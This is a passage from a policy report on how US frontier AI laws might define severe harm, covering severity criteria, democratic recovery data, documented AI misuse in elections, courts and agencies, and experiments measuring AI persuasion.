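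Companies use these criteria to decide which harms to address first, so they judge a harm's severity relative to the other harms they have found. That works for setting priorities but not for a statute, because companies could rate the same harm differently. A legislature that borrowed the criteria would have to add a fixed benchmark.

Article 7 of the AI Act sets a benchmark with no numerical threshold. The European Commission may add a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list if the use falls in an area already covered and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses on the list. The Commission must consider 11 criteria, including the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people or to "disproportionately affect a particular group", whether people can opt out, how easily someone can correct the outcome, the benefits of the system, and the remedies in existing law. The article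 applies from December 2027 and covers particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models, but a frontier law could copy the method of comparing a new harm with listed ones.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance from a human rights organization separate from the EU. It adopts the UN's three criteria and adds probability. Its scope criterion includes how long the harm lasts and how it adds to the effects of similar systems, so it can capture gradual harm. For human rights, which concern individuals, an assessor may give weight both to grave harm to a few people and to lighter harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, which concern institutions, the assessor looks for widespread and long-lasting effects.

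*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists six "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk. The risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, develops faster than people can respond, sets off chain reactions, is hard or impossible to reverse, or lets a few actors cause disproportionate damage. Speed and chain reactions have no direct counterpart in the UN criteria. They could be useful before a model's release, when a developer can measure how fast the model completes an attack but can only guess at the number of victims. The code does not assign weights to the six characteristics.

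### Grading a leak of biometric data

Suppose thieves direct a frontier model to break into a company that verifies identities online. They publish the face scans and fingerprints of 10 million customers. The leak would not count under the state acts, because people direct the attack. An assessor who considered this risk before the model's release could grade it in six steps, using HUDERIA's criteria:

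1. Identify the right and the people. The leak violates privacy. The customers include a few people in hiding from violent partners.
2. Grade the gravity. Most customers face a higher risk of fraud, but a published face scan could help someone find and kill a person in hiding.
3. Estimate the scope. The leak exposes 10 million people, probably for life.
4. Judge reversibility. Nobody can recall every copy, and customers cannot replace their fingerprints.
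5. Estimate the probability, using tests of the model's hacking skills and evidence about how well companies protect such data.
6. Combine the results. HUDERIA lets the assessor choose a numerical score, a risk matrix or a set of rules.

Two careful assessors could still reach different grades.

| Question | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| How grave is it? | Moderate, because most victims face only inconvenience or fraud | Very grave, because some victims could die |
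| How many people does it affect? | 50,000, the number whose data criminals will probably misuse | 10 million, because everyone has lost control of their data |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, because banks can stop accepting the stolen fingerprints | No, because the data will stay public |
| How likely is it? | 1% a year | 10% a year |

Legal definitions could settle two of these disputes. Under the UN guide, an action harms human rights when it "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy a right, which supports counting all 10 million people. The AI Act settles reversibility by stating that outcomes harming fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The assessors would still disagree about gravity and probability, but their disagreement about probability would matter less because, under the UN guide, a low probability alone does not justify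 giving a severe harm lower priority.

A harm's severity grade could depend on who is counted as affected. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, a breach affecting 10 million people is "severe", while one affecting 50,000 is only "substantial".

### What it means to undo a harm

Irreversibility is a useful test only for harms that are already grave, because every harm is irreversible in a trivial sense. If an AI system deletes someone's only photographs of a holiday, the loss is permanent, but no legislature would call it a catastrophe. The UN's idea of an equivalent position excludes some trivial cases, such as a stolen $20 that can be refunded, but it does not exclude the lost photographs.

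The AI Act's rule creates a different problem by treating all harm to fundamental rights as hard to reverse. This criterion therefore cannot distinguish a discriminatory job rejection that an employer corrects the next day from a leak with lifelong effects. The rule avoids arguments about whether a particular harm is reversible, but other criteria are then needed to rank these harms by severity.

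Whether a harm is reversible also depends on how quickly someone responds. In the UN guide's example, unfairly dismissed workers may have to move away for other jobs if their case takes too long, which makes it harder to reinstate them. Whether a model's error causes permanent harm could likewise depend on whether the country has fast appeals, so a developer that sells the model worldwide cannot give one answer for every country.

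New technology can also change how severe an irreversible harm is. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The agency said thieves could do little with fingerprints at the time, but that this might change. An assessor could have known that the victims would never get new fingerprints, but not how much that would matter 20 years later.

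### How often democracies recover

Damage to democracy is a better-studied case. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses experts' ratings to track how democratic each country is. It counts 99 periods of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80% of the 99. In 46% of the 99, it broke down and then returned, which V-Dem calls a U-turn. Reversals came on average within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has regained its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years.

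Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how complete such recoveries are. Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) reports that V-Dem researchers found 102 U-turns since 1900, 90% of which restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines 21 cases since 1994 in which a country went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Only two, Mali and Malawi, kept their restored level of democracy for five years, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth. The paper reports that 81.8% of recoveries before 1994 lasted.

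The contrast between the two periods is less certain than it looks. Five of the 21 recent recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Two of the other 16 lasted, which is 12.5%, slightly more than the paper's 10.5%. The earlier figure of 81.8% does not match a whole number of the paper's 19 older cases. But even if all five of the newest last, only seven of the 21, or a third, will have passed the five-year test.

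Vox concluded that the two studies are more consistent than they seem. V-Dem's researchers measured whether countries recovered, while Bianchi and colleagues measured whether the recoveries lasted. The V-Dem total also includes many countries that were never democratic. By Bianchi and colleagues' count, 36 of 68 U-turns up to 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies.

Recoveries can fail because authoritarian leaders leave loyal judges and officials behind. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal that the Law and Justice party had packed obstructed the next government's efforts to make the media less political. In a WBAA radio interview, *After backsliding, democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026), Cheeseman warns that such holdovers can make a country look more fully recovered than it is. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, Zambia still technically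 qualifies as a U-turn although it is sliding back toward autocracy.

If the law covered only permanent damage, a developer could argue that the collapse of a democracy does not qualify, because about half of the countries where this happens recover soon afterward. The code of practice has a better definition, which includes changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. The collapse of a democracy would almost always meet this definition, even if democracy eventually returned.

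These figures are only a starting point for judging harm from AI. They describe the decline of whole political systems, so they are little help in estimating how long the damage from one forged recording would last. They may also overstate how readily a country would recover from a takeover that relies on AI. V-Dem attributes most recent recoveries to courts, elections, opposition coalitions and mass protest, and a ruler with the surveillance tools and obedient AI systems that Forethought describes could suppress all of these.

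### Counting people

A threshold based on the number of people affected can include losses that casualty and dollar thresholds leave out. Someone who loses a vote or control of their medical records counts as one person, and nobody has to put a dollar value on the loss. This kind of threshold also counts rich and poor people equally, whereas damage to wealthy people's property reaches $1 billion sooner.

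The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess systemic risks at least once a year, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and children. The Act sets no minimum number of victims for a harm to count, but its recitals suggest considering whether a harm could affect many people and how hard it would be to reverse.

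The American state acts could follow the European design by keeping their computing and revenue thresholds and replacing the casualty and dollar thresholds with severity criteria. Few companies would have to comply, though each would have to assess more harms.

Companies and regulators can disagree about how many users to count. The online retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act, arguing that only about 30 million of its users should count because the rest did not see other sellers' products. The European Commission counted more than 83 million, and the EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. An AI model's users would be harder to count because other companies build the model into their own products.

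The number of users is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one person with a video generator can deceive 50 million viewers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes harms that stay mostly with the people involved in an activity from those that spill over to others. A leak of genetic data spills over because it reveals information about relatives who never gave a sample.

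A threshold based on the number of victims can exclude severe harm to every member of a small group. Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts off public benefits to all 4,000 members of an Indigenous community. The harm would fall far below the sample clause's threshold of 100,000 people. HUDERIA addresses this through "exposure", the proportion of a group that a system harms, which in this case is 100%.

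Proportions are easier to manipulate than counts, because almost any harm affects all of some group if the assessor defines the group narrowly enough. A statute could prevent this by using only groups that civil rights law already protects, such as those defined by race, religion or disability. It would then miss similar harm to a small town or to the journalists who cover one government.

A workable clause would cover only harms that are grave and also either irreversible or broad, with breadth measured by the number of people affected or the share of a protected group. The lost photographs would not qualify because the harm is not grave, and neither would a slight political slant in answers to 100 million users. The loss of benefits would qualify if it left the 4,000 people without food or housing. Whether the biometric leak qualified would depend on which assessor's view of gravity the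 law adopted. A legislature could reduce that uncertainty by listing a few examples of grave harm for developers to compare with their own cases, much as the AI Act does with high-risk uses.

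## How much harm AI has done to elections, courts and legislatures

By the end of the US midterm elections in November 2026, people had used AI to deceive voters, judges and officials, but nobody has shown that it changed the result of a national election or stopped a court or legislature from working. The harm is best documented in courts. Campaigns use far more AI than they did two years ago, but its effect on votes is unknown. Legislatures and government agencies rarely check who wrote the messages they receive.

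### Elections

AI makes it easy to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said, or to invent journalists. In one 2026 ad, a lifelike fake of James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". The fact-checking site PolitiFact reports that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking Talarico over several days. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says some legitimate outlets published the operatives' work.

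The best numbers are for political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million spent. By mid-October the project had found 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending, Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

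That multiple starts from a small base, since it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The tracking firm AdImpact had projected $10.8 billion in political advertising for the midterms, which would put the AI ads below 2% of the total. But the Wesleyan researchers are sure their count is too low. They rely on news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing to find AI ads. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads they had found by September carried none. None of these figures measures deception, because the count includes ads with harmless AI visuals as well as fake speech.

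Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which chatbots and Google's AI summaries correctly answered most questions about how, when and where to vote 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. It also cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults, or roughly 21 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about voting procedures, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer, though most of them would not have lost their vote as a result.

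The midterms passed fairly calmly. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, based on monitoring of online communities, found that the results raised tensions but did not lead to disruptive activity.

### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the closest thing to an election catastrophe that people blame on AI. Calin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled at about 5%, won the first round in November. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) recounts that the Constitutional Court upheld the result on December 2 and annulled it on December 6. By then, Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

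Between the two rulings, the president declassified intelligence files. AP's *Romania’s top court annuls first round of presidential vote* reports that the files described an alleged Russian campaign of thousands of social media accounts promoting Georgescu on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram. The head of the court later pointed to a "spectacular surge in popularity" with no declared spending, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*. OSW (2024), a research institute in Warsaw, considered the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful.

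In its written reasons, the court mentioned the opaque use of AI in the campaign, but it did not identify a particular model or fake video or estimate how many voters AI deceived. Running a network of thousands of accounts takes coordination and money more than an advanced model. The Romanian case therefore shows how much damage online manipulation, or a court's belief in it, can do to an election, but it is poor evidence about the harm done by AI.

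### The skeptical reading of 2024

Studies mostly found that 2024 was not the year of the AI election that many people had expected. PolitiFact found that many viral fakes were "cheap fakes", real footage deceptively edited without AI. Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones could have been reproduced cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election.

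Evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts the earlier view that campaigns hardly used AI, but nobody has yet traced a change in votes to it. That was always weaker evidence of no effect than it looked, because no study could observe how the same electorate would have voted without the fakes. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close race and still be almost impossible to detect. Persuasion experiments don't solve this problem, because they measure how a model changes individual people's opinions, not election results.

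### Courts

The usual problem in courts is citations to cases that do not exist. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, it makes some up, and the lawyer files them without checking. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or suspected such material. It passed 500 cases worldwide in November 2025, and Charlotin said that year that the rate had risen from about two a week to two or three a day.

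The consequences can be serious for the people involved:

- ChatGPT invented police testimony that a lawyer then used in a murder appeal, and New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
- A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
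- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and imposed costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

Judges do not always catch the errors. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on fictitious precedents. That October, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi who had withdrawn rulings full of errors acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft them. Fake evidence has also appeared in court. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing dispute after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness.

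Fabricated citations in court filings are much easier to attribute to AI than harms to elections, since anyone can check whether a case exists and lawyers often admit what they did. Lawyers still share the blame because they have a duty to read what they cite, and some fail to do so even after being caught. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the false statements of law in place.

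American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so even several thousand bad filings would be a tiny share. The true number of bad filings is higher than any database shows, because courts can count only the errors that someone notices. Nothing so far suggests that a whole court system has become unreliable, which a severity test like the one in the sample clause would require.

### Legislatures and agencies

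Elected officials read their mail partly to learn what voters want, and US agencies must consider public comments before they adopt most rules. If one lobbyist can pose as 20,000 citizens, officials may mistake the lobbyist's views for the public's and act on them.

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would notice AI-written emails. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from that year, wrote the rest. On three of the six policy issues, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they answered GPT-3's emails about two percentage points less often. The replies show that the emails took up staff time, but they don't prove that anyone believed the senders were real, since many offices answer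 every email.

A year earlier, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. The federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss then asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, and they did no better than chance. He told the agency, which removed the machine-written comments.

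Outside experiments, the clearest case comes from Southern California, where opponents of new rules on gas heaters used an AI-assisted platform called CiviClick to send the regional air regulator more than 20,000 comments. The regulator's board rejected the rules in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that some of the supposed senders had told the agency they had not written any comments. Businesses and local officials also opposed the rules, so no one can say whether the comments decided the vote.

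People faked public opinion on a larger scale before they had language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) describes how telecom companies hired firms that filed comments in the names of invented and dead people. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that dead people's names appeared again that year on comments supporting a proposed rule on retirement accounts. Those later comments may or may not have involved AI.

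Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on a government proposal without writing extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the government's comment form let a person claim to represent up to 999,999 others. When they tested it, the count on one proposal rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

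A flood of comments also has limited legal force. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and a rule rarely attracts 100,000. The greater danger may be that useful comments get lost. Agencies can use AI to sort them, but they are also using it more broadly in rulemaking. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that this broader use will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

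### Incidents and slow erosion

A forged recording released on the eve of an election is an incident that investigators can examine, because it has a date, a maker and often an identifiable tool. They have no such event to examine if voters gradually stop believing any recording.

| Institution | An incident | Slow erosion | Why AI may not be the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | A fake voice tells people not to vote | Voters dismiss genuine recordings | Politicians denied true stories long before AI |
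| Courts | A ruling relies on invented cases | Every filing takes longer to check | Lawyers neglect to read their sources |
| Legislatures and agencies | One campaign sends 20,000 fake comments | Officials stop trusting public comments | Lobbyists already faked public support |

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry about the erosion of trust as well as the fakes themselves. Politicians can already exploit doubt. In 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that a politician who falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation gained more support than one who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic did not work against video,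 but the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing AI video was rare, so video may offer less protection now.

AI's contribution to this erosion is very hard to measure because most of the decline came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Pew found that 77% of Americans trusted the federal government most of the time in 1964, compared with 20% in 2022. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist survey in which 85% thought that AI political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. Such fears can lower trust even if few people see a fake.

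A law that counts only a "single incident" can miss harm spread across many small incidents, even if its threshold is low. Suppose 10,000 lawyers each file one invented citation in a year, and each filing takes up a combined ten hours of the court's and the other side's time. The legal system loses 100,000 hours, but no single filing accounts for more than ten. Even if the law let officials add up the filings, they would still have to show that one developer's model materially contributed, and the lawyers may have used six different chatbots. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) argue that existing risk assessments overlook this "procedural erosion" and propose a score for the severity of harms to democracy. They have not tested the score on real cases, and they concede that it may fail to capture lost civic trust.

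### Frontier models or any model

Most of the harms on record did not need a frontier model. GPT-3, which generated the emails to legislators, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a 300th of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. Weiss used its smaller predecessor. In January 2024 a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, and the man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Better models should, if anything, produce fewer invented citations. Europe's drafters faced the same difficulty when they asked which risks were specific to the most advanced capabilities.

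A frontier law is the wrong place for rules on fake citations or cloned voices. Court rules and election law can apply to the lawyer or campaign regardless of which model they used. If the law instead put a duty on frontier developers, a determined propagandist would switch to a smaller model that anyone can download.

The argument is weaker for operations that depend on scale and autonomy. Republican strategists already use AI to simulate voters' reactions to events, and one told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026) that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them. Holding millions of separate conversations, remembering each one and adjusting the approach may well require a more capable model than writing a fake letter does. Large developers can also see patterns of misuse that nobody else can. OpenAI found the Iranian operation on its own service and chose to disclose it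 publicly. None of the three state acts would have required it to report the operation, because the operatives controlled the model throughout.

Such operations could belong in the definition even without a past catastrophe. The state acts cover the danger of biological attacks that depend on AI, although no such attack is known. For elections, though, there is no evidence of a path from a model's ability to persuade or impersonate people to a result that voters did not choose.

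## Whether mass manipulation can be measured before a model is released

Frontier AI laws make developers assess risks in advance, so adding mass manipulation to the definition would achieve little unless developers can test for it. Researchers can now measure how much a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, but it is much harder to tell how much of that change is manipulation or how it would affect an election.

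### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults. Each participant was paid to discuss one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points. Someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees, so this figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

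*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change support for real candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that their preferences shifted by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Scientific American reports larger shifts among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The shift reached double digits when people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Voters probably have weaker opinions about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, so less prominent contests may be easier to influence.

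In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, one model raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers did.

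Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that just over a third of the American shift lasted that long, but when they compared the groups directly, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2026 study had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

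### What makes a model persuasive

In the 2025 British experiments, giving a model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting each person's psychology. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped much more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

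*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger figure for personalization, from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 using personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters without such data, so the figure combines the effect of personalization with the effect of using AI.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how many claims it makes. In the 2026 study, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' advantage disappeared.

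A model's training affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points of persuasion, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the less persuasive version of GPT-4o by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and having a second model, a modified GPT-4o, pick the one most likely to persuade.

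### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate.

When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So the false claims may not be what persuaded people, and may be a byproduct of making so many claims.

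People in the 2026 study were bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A developer therefore can't rely on users to report when a model is misleading them.

### From a conversation to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, and in the 2026 study the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long talking to a campaign's chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more wary. Outside an experiment, voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news, and opponents can tell them that the chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models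 reduces persuasive abilities*, an experimental study, found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. After talking to the pro-Harris model, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points. Lin and colleagues' other figures imply that Trump's share fell by about 0.8 points, so the margin between the candidates moved by about 3 points, or roughly three votes for every 100 conversations. If election day is a month later and a third of the effect lasts until then, the shift falls to about one vote for every 100 conversations.

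The table applies these numbers to a state with 5 million voters. The figures for reach and uptake are guesses. In the first case, a campaign invites voters to chat with its AI. In the second, a popular AI assistant favors one candidate whenever users ask about politics.

| | Campaign chatbot | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters the AI reaches | 60%, or 3 million | 50%, or 2.5 million |
| Share of those who have a full conversation | 3% | 30% |
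| Conversations | 90,000 | 750,000 |
| Immediate change in the margin | 2,700 votes | 22,500 votes |
| Change remaining after a month | 900 votes | 7,500 votes |

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Neither AI would have overturned that result with conversations held a month before the election, but the slanted assistant would have with conversations held in the last few days. To change the result from a month ahead, an AI would need about 1.2 million conversations, or nearly one for every four voters.

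The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It treats stated intentions as votes, leaves out any AI working for the other side, and assumes that a slanted assistant persuades as well as one openly instructed to persuade. It also counts only one conversation per person, although many people use an assistant every day. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

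Before releasing a model, its developer can measure how much one conversation influences a person and, with enough time, how quickly that influence fades. But the total effect depends mostly on how many people the model reaches and how many of them engage with it, which most developers can only guess. The company behind a popular assistant is an exception because it already knows how many people ask the assistant about politics.

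### How developers handle the risk

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". These changes must also result in additional harm "at severe scale", which Google does not quantify. Google calls the level "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent".

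Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the company tests models for manipulation. Researchers randomly assign people to a comparison group without AI, a model they explicitly steer, or a model they do not, then measure changes in attitudes and behavior. The tests cover how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had not reached any of the company's critical levels.

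OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion. Its first framework tracked it, and in August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in that category. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists persuasion neither among the dangers it tracks nor among those that need more research. To be tracked, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

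OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The severity criterion alone excludes most political manipulation, much as the thresholds in the state laws do. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that persuasion no longer counted even as a subject for research. Fortune (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who pointed out that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters because further training can make models much more persuasive.

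Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published policies in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 28, 2026, which has one section on manipulation and another on loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code of practice. Only the European code requires developers to assess manipulation, so it is the more likely reason for the section. The older framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, still governs the most serious risks.

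### What a threshold could measure

A legislature could require persuasion tests today, but blocking a release over any score would be premature because there is no good basis for choosing a score above which a model is dangerous. One obvious cutoff is being more persuasive than a human expert, but that would cover models the public already uses, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were in the 2026 study. A higher cutoff would be arbitrary because no study links a particular score to harm in an election.

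Testing is practical but requires many participants. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points after researchers account for their starting opinions, a standard sample-size rule gives about 1,600 people per group to detect a 2-point difference reliably. A third of that effect might last a month, but detecting it would take nine times as many people, or about 14,400 per group, and delay the result by a month. A developer could more easily measure the immediate effect and use studies of earlier models to estimate how fast it will fade.

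A more basic problem is that these experiments measure persuasion, and changing someone's mind with accurate arguments is not manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing how people's opinions change after talking to a model with how they change in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss policies with one another after reading balanced information. If a model moves people in a different direction, something other than good arguments may be changing their minds. The method is useful for research but awkward for a statute, because it treats past poll results as the standard for healthy opinion. It also can't assess issues that no such poll has covered.

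Accuracy scores would draw officials into partisan disputes, even though they look simpler. Lin and colleagues used an AI fact-checker that agreed well overall with professional fact-checkers. But it gave zero out of 100 both to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, partly because they were one-sided, as campaign speech usually is. Across the three countries, models also made less accurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, so a regulator who used such scores would soon be accused of bias.

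A better rule would require developers to test for specific deceptive acts. They would ask the model to pose as a local voter, invent a quotation, hide who is paying for a message or give a false voting date, and record how often it complied. They would also test whether the model could run thousands of such conversations without human help, and measure how much it changes people's opinions compared with a professional canvasser and a short campaign video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) already compares chatbots with a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the same position.

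Under this rule, developers would have to report a high persuasion score, but the score alone would not count as manipulation. A model would meet the threshold only if it was highly persuasive and would also deceive people on a large scale. Ordinary advertising and campaigning, including exaggeration, emotional appeals and one-sided arguments, would not count because none of these is on the list of deceptive acts. The rule would apply to the developer's tests, not to anything a campaign publishes, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

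A regulator would learn little from such tests about models that other people modify after release. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that matched GPT-4o took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. A rule limited to frontier models would therefore not require anyone to test it.

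## Whether the law can recognize small harms spread across millions of people

Many of the harms that frontier AI laws leave out are small for each victim. In the earlier example, a company's AI overcharges 60 million people by $20 each. The total is $1.2 billion, but almost none of the victims would hire a lawyer to recover $20. American and European courts hear cases about small losses, but they differ on which kinds of loss count, what a victim has to prove, and whether one person may sue on behalf of millions.

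### Standing in US federal courts

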